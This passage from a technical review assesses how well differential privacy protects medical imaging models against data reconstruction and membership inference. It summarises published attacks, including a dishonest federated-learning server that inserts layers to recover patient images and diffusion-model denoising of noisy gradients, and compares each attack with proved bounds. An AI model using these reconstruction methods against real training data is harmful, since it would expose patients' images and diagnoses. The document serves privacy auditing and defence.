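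These attackers differ in both knowledge and access, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A server that coordinates training between hospitals may know nothing about the patients but choose the network that every hospital trains. A patient's colleague may know the patient's age and symptoms but see only the finished classifier. Most research on weaker attackers assumes they have less knowledge but the same access.

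### An attacker who knows only the size of the image

Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, analyse an attacker who controls the network but knows nothing about the images. The attacker replaces the network with a single layer that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, and uses that sum as the loss. The gradient for each weight is then the pixel itself, so without privacy a single update on a single image reveals the whole image. Under DP-SGD the attacker receives

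$$\hat{x} = \beta x + \xi, \qquad \beta = \min\!\big(1, C/\lVert x\rVert\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I).$$

Clipping only makes the picture fainter, and the noise does the real damage. The expected pixel error is at least $\sigma^2C^2$. The expected correlation between the original and the reconstruction, which ignores brightness and contrast, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+N\sigma^2}}$$

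for an image with $N$ pixel values. Clipping limits the length of the whole image to $C$, so a typical pixel carries at most $C/\sqrt{N}$ of signal against noise of $\sigma C$. If the attacker gets $T$ noisy copies of one image and can tell that they belong together, averaging them divides $\sigma^2$ by $T$.

The next table gives some of the paper's examples, for an image with 1,000 pixel values and $C = 1$. The third column is the proved limit for an attacker who picks from ten candidates.

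| σ | Copies | Correct match among ten, at most | Pixel error, at least | Correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.2% | 10,000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 38.9% | 1.0 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 10 | 97.0% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.953 |

In the third row, an attacker with a list of candidate images can almost always pick the right one, while an attacker without a list reconstructs an image that barely resembles it. The argument for a large ε depends on this difference between the two attackers.

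The reconstruction error rarely falls far below its expected value. For an image with 50 pixel values and σ = C = 1, the formula in the paper gives about a 0.1% chance that the error is below 0.5, and this chance shrinks quickly as images get larger.

The pixel-error limit applies only to the raw output of this one attack, and a sensible attacker could do better. With σ = C = 1 the limit is 1.0, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who guesses mid-grey everywhere never has an error above 0.25. The limit also changes with the clipping limit, since raising $C$ tenfold raises the minimum error a hundredfold while the matching attacker does exactly as well as before. Ziller, Riess and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too optimistic, because real attackers often have similar images, and they recommend always reporting these limits alongside the worst-case ones.

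### An attacker with similar images

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, gave the same attacker some knowledge of what images look like. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. The attack uses one as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the clipped, noisy image from the gradient, as before, and rescales it.
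2. The attacker finds the stage of the diffusion model's own noising process that has the same amount of noise.
3. The model removes the noise from that stage onwards, without adding any fresh randomness, so that the result stays close to the target.

They tested the attack on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of celebrity faces, and ImageNet. They describe the noise by μ, which is 1/σ for a single update. At μ = 5 or below, the reconstructions resembled their targets no more than any two test images resemble each other. Between about 5 and 20, the reconstructions showed the right kind of subject, often with the right colours or gender, but not the same picture. Above 20, they came closer to the original as μ increased. The errors were smaller than the minimum for an attacker without prior knowledge, but larger than those of an attacker who had a list of 256 images including the target.

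A diffusion model always produces a plausible picture, so the attacker has to work out which details are real. Schwethelm and colleagues generated five versions from each noisy image and looked for features that stayed the same. The similarity among the five versions was a good estimate of their similarity to the original, which the attacker never sees.

The attack worked less well when the diffusion model had been trained on a different kind of image from those it was reconstructing. A model trained on ImageNet did worse on faces than one trained on faces, and worse still on chest X-rays, though with little noise it still produced reasonable reconstructions of both. This weakness may not protect hospitals much, because an attacker could train on large public collections of chest X-rays.

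If a whole training run has μ = 5, its ε is about 33 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the best membership test could be right 99.4% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes tell almost with certainty whether an image was in the training data, even when the noise hides what the image looks like.

Risk also depends on what an attacker knows about a particular person. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that under realistic assumptions reconstruction robustness can give misleading estimates of risk, and that attackers can exceed its stated limits. This could happen, for example, if someone calculates a limit for an attacker who finds ten diagnoses equally likely, but the real attacker knows which drugs the patient takes and can rule out all but two. In that case the theorem still holds, but the calculation used the wrong prior.

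Real attacks can also fall well short of the limits. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* reports an experiment on US census survey data in which an attack recovered people's sex 65% of the time, against a proved limit of 84%. For some attributes the limits were vacuous because blind guessing was already so accurate.

### Three medical datasets and three attackers

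The most prominent argument for a very large ε comes from Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*. The journal version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, followed in 2024. They trained models from scratch on three datasets:

- RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which the model sorts into 165 classes.
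- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model decides whether a lesion needs immediate treatment, as 1,954 of them do.
- MSD Liver has 131 CT scans. The model marks which points in each scan belong to the liver and which to a tumour.

For the first two they report Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones, no matter how unequal the classes are in size. For the liver scans they use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the region the model marks and the true region, and is 1 when the two match exactly.

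They considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker has the target image on a list and only has to match it. The "relaxed" attacker doesn't have the image, but has an algorithm that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and only has to decide which happened. They computed proven limits for these two attackers.

Ziller and colleagues ran the "realistic" attack, in which the attacker is a dishonest server in federated learning that knows the size of the images but not their contents. The server puts two extra layers in front of the network and sets the batch size to one. In the first layer, dividing the gradient for each weight by the gradient for the intercept gives a pixel, just as it gives a patient's features in logistic regression. Ziller and colleagues counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to any reconstruction was above 80%.

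All private models used δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | ε | Model's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Measured attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 0.650 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 0.688 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 0.700 | 13% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 0.708 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0.718 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
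| | 8 | 0.375 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 0.428 | 22% | 0.78% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 0.520 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0.517 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (liver / tumour) | 1 | 0.43 / 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | 0.75 / 0.03 | 18% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 0.79 / 0.06 | 74% | 27% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 0.91 / 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0.92 / 0.28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

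At an ε of a billion, the models for the two small datasets did about as well as models trained without differential privacy, and the attack still recovered nothing. Ziller and colleagues conclude that very large values of ε can stop reconstruction with a negligible loss of accuracy, and that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent.

The worst-case limits at ε = 8 are higher for smaller datasets, rising from 0.04% on RadImageNet to 18% on the liver scans. Most of that rise probably comes from the attacker having fewer candidate images to choose from. If the number of candidates is set to the number of images in each dataset, the Gaussian formula gives 0.05%, 1.4% and 18% for the three datasets, close to the published figures. An attacker who had narrowed RadImageNet down to 131 images would also face a limit of about 18%.

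### Whether a very large ε is enough

The RadImageNet results don't support choosing a very large ε. Reducing ε from 10¹² to 32 lowers the score by 0.008 and the worst-case limit from 100% to 13%. Reducing it to 8 lowers the score by 0.021 in total and the limit to 0.04%. The argument for an enormous ε comes from the small datasets, where scores drop severely at moderate values. At ε = 20 the liver model could hardly find tumours, although it was poor at this even without privacy.

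The measured 0% comes from a single attack that uses no knowledge of medical images. On HAM10000 at ε = 10⁹, the noise multiplier in the attack was only 0.02. For an image with 50,000 pixel values, the no-prior formula limits the correlation to 0.22 for one noisy copy, which fits the attack's failure. But private training on this dataset made 100 passes through the data. If an attacker could match up and average 100 copies of the same image, the limit would rise to 0.91, which is high enough for a recognisable picture.

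An attack that uses a diffusion model might not need the averaging. A noise multiplier of 0.02 means μ = 50 for each update, and the attack of Schwethelm and colleagues produced good likenesses when μ was above about 20. That attack used a simpler network, and it would need a diffusion model trained on skin lesions, but it would probably recover more than 0% here. Even the original attack reconstructed 39% of the liver scans with a structural similarity of at least 90% at ε = 10¹⁵.

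The test favored the attacker in other respects. Any hospital that checked the network would notice the extra layers. When the server could change the network but had to use the real batch size of 3,328, it recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without differential privacy. A hospital that trains its own classifier and publishes only the final weights isn't exposed to this attack, so the fall from 100% to 0% overstates how much protection the noise would add for that hospital.

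A reconstruction can identify someone even if it misses the 80% threshold, which counts only close copies. The diffusion attack often got a person's gender right in pictures that were plainly not the original, and Ziller and colleagues mention that researchers have matched the outline of a face in an MRI scan to public photographs. The attack results don't show how many images revealed this much about a person.

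The largest gap in Ziller and colleagues' argument is its treatment of membership inference, which they consider to be of very low practical relevance because the attacker must already have the record and learns only one bit. In a dataset built around one disease, however, that bit may reveal the diagnosis. *Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) used abdominal scans of 1,625 patients, 867 of whom had pancreatic cancer, so anyone known to be in that dataset has a 53% chance of having had the disease. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) lists exposure of a patient's presence in the training data as a separate risk. The attacker may not need the exact image either, because different chest X-rays of the same patient are easy to match, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note.

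At ε = 10⁹, differential privacy guarantees essentially nothing against membership inference, although DP-SGD has weakened real membership attacks even at values of ε too large for a meaningful guarantee. Ziller and colleagues accept that smaller values are still necessary where membership must stay secret. They also warn that future attacks may come closer to the proved limits and that their results do not justify an arbitrarily large ε. Their narrower claim that a little noise is better than none is well supported, but there is much weaker evidence that a hospital using ε = 10⁹ has adequately protected its data against reconstruction.

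### Accuracy across patient groups

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some patients than for others, using 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients from a German university hospital. They pre-trained a network on 210,652 public chest X-rays, then trained it to detect eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Its AUC fell from 89.7% without differential privacy to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29.

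The loss at ε = 7.9 ranged from 1.6 points for fluid on the right side to 3.8 points for congestion. The loss was not related to the number of examples of a finding in the data (a correlation of 0.06). Findings that were hard to detect without privacy tended to lose the most.

For age and sex, they compared the share of correct predictions in each group with that among other patients. All models, private or not, did slightly worse on patients over 70, and privacy didn't widen that gap. The models did best on patients under 30, although they were the smallest group, and this advantage grew as ε fell. The likely reason is that young people's X-rays are easier to read, because young patients can hold still and breathe in properly and have fewer other illnesses. The models did slightly better on women than on men, with no clear link to ε.

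The results on the pancreatic scans were less reassuring. At ε = 8 the private model was not significantly worse than the non-private one, but at ε of about 1 and below it performed noticeably worse on older patients. The model was trained on only 975 scans, without pre-training. Its δ was 0.001, about one divided by the number of training scans, which is much looser than is usually advised.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. This holds for common findings in a large dataset but is little evidence about rare diseases. They ran no attacks, so the protection they describe is only what ε guarantees. For the X-rays, ε applies to each image rather than each patient, and the average patient has more than four images. Under the general rule for groups of records, a patient with four images has an ε of 1.2 when the stated value is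 0.29. When the stated value is 7.9, that patient has an ε of 32 and a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The ε for RadImageNet also applies to each image, and nobody can calculate the guarantee per patient because the data don't show which images belong to the same person.

Better training could make some of the very large values of ε unnecessary, but Mokhtari and colleagues found that progress on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to medical images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that, in private medical image analysis, the kind of images used for pre-training affects the balance between privacy and accuracy more than the training objective does. Ziller and colleagues had avoided pre-training because they considered ImageNet a poor preparation for medical images and private medical collections a privacy risk,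 since a model can also leak its pre-training data.
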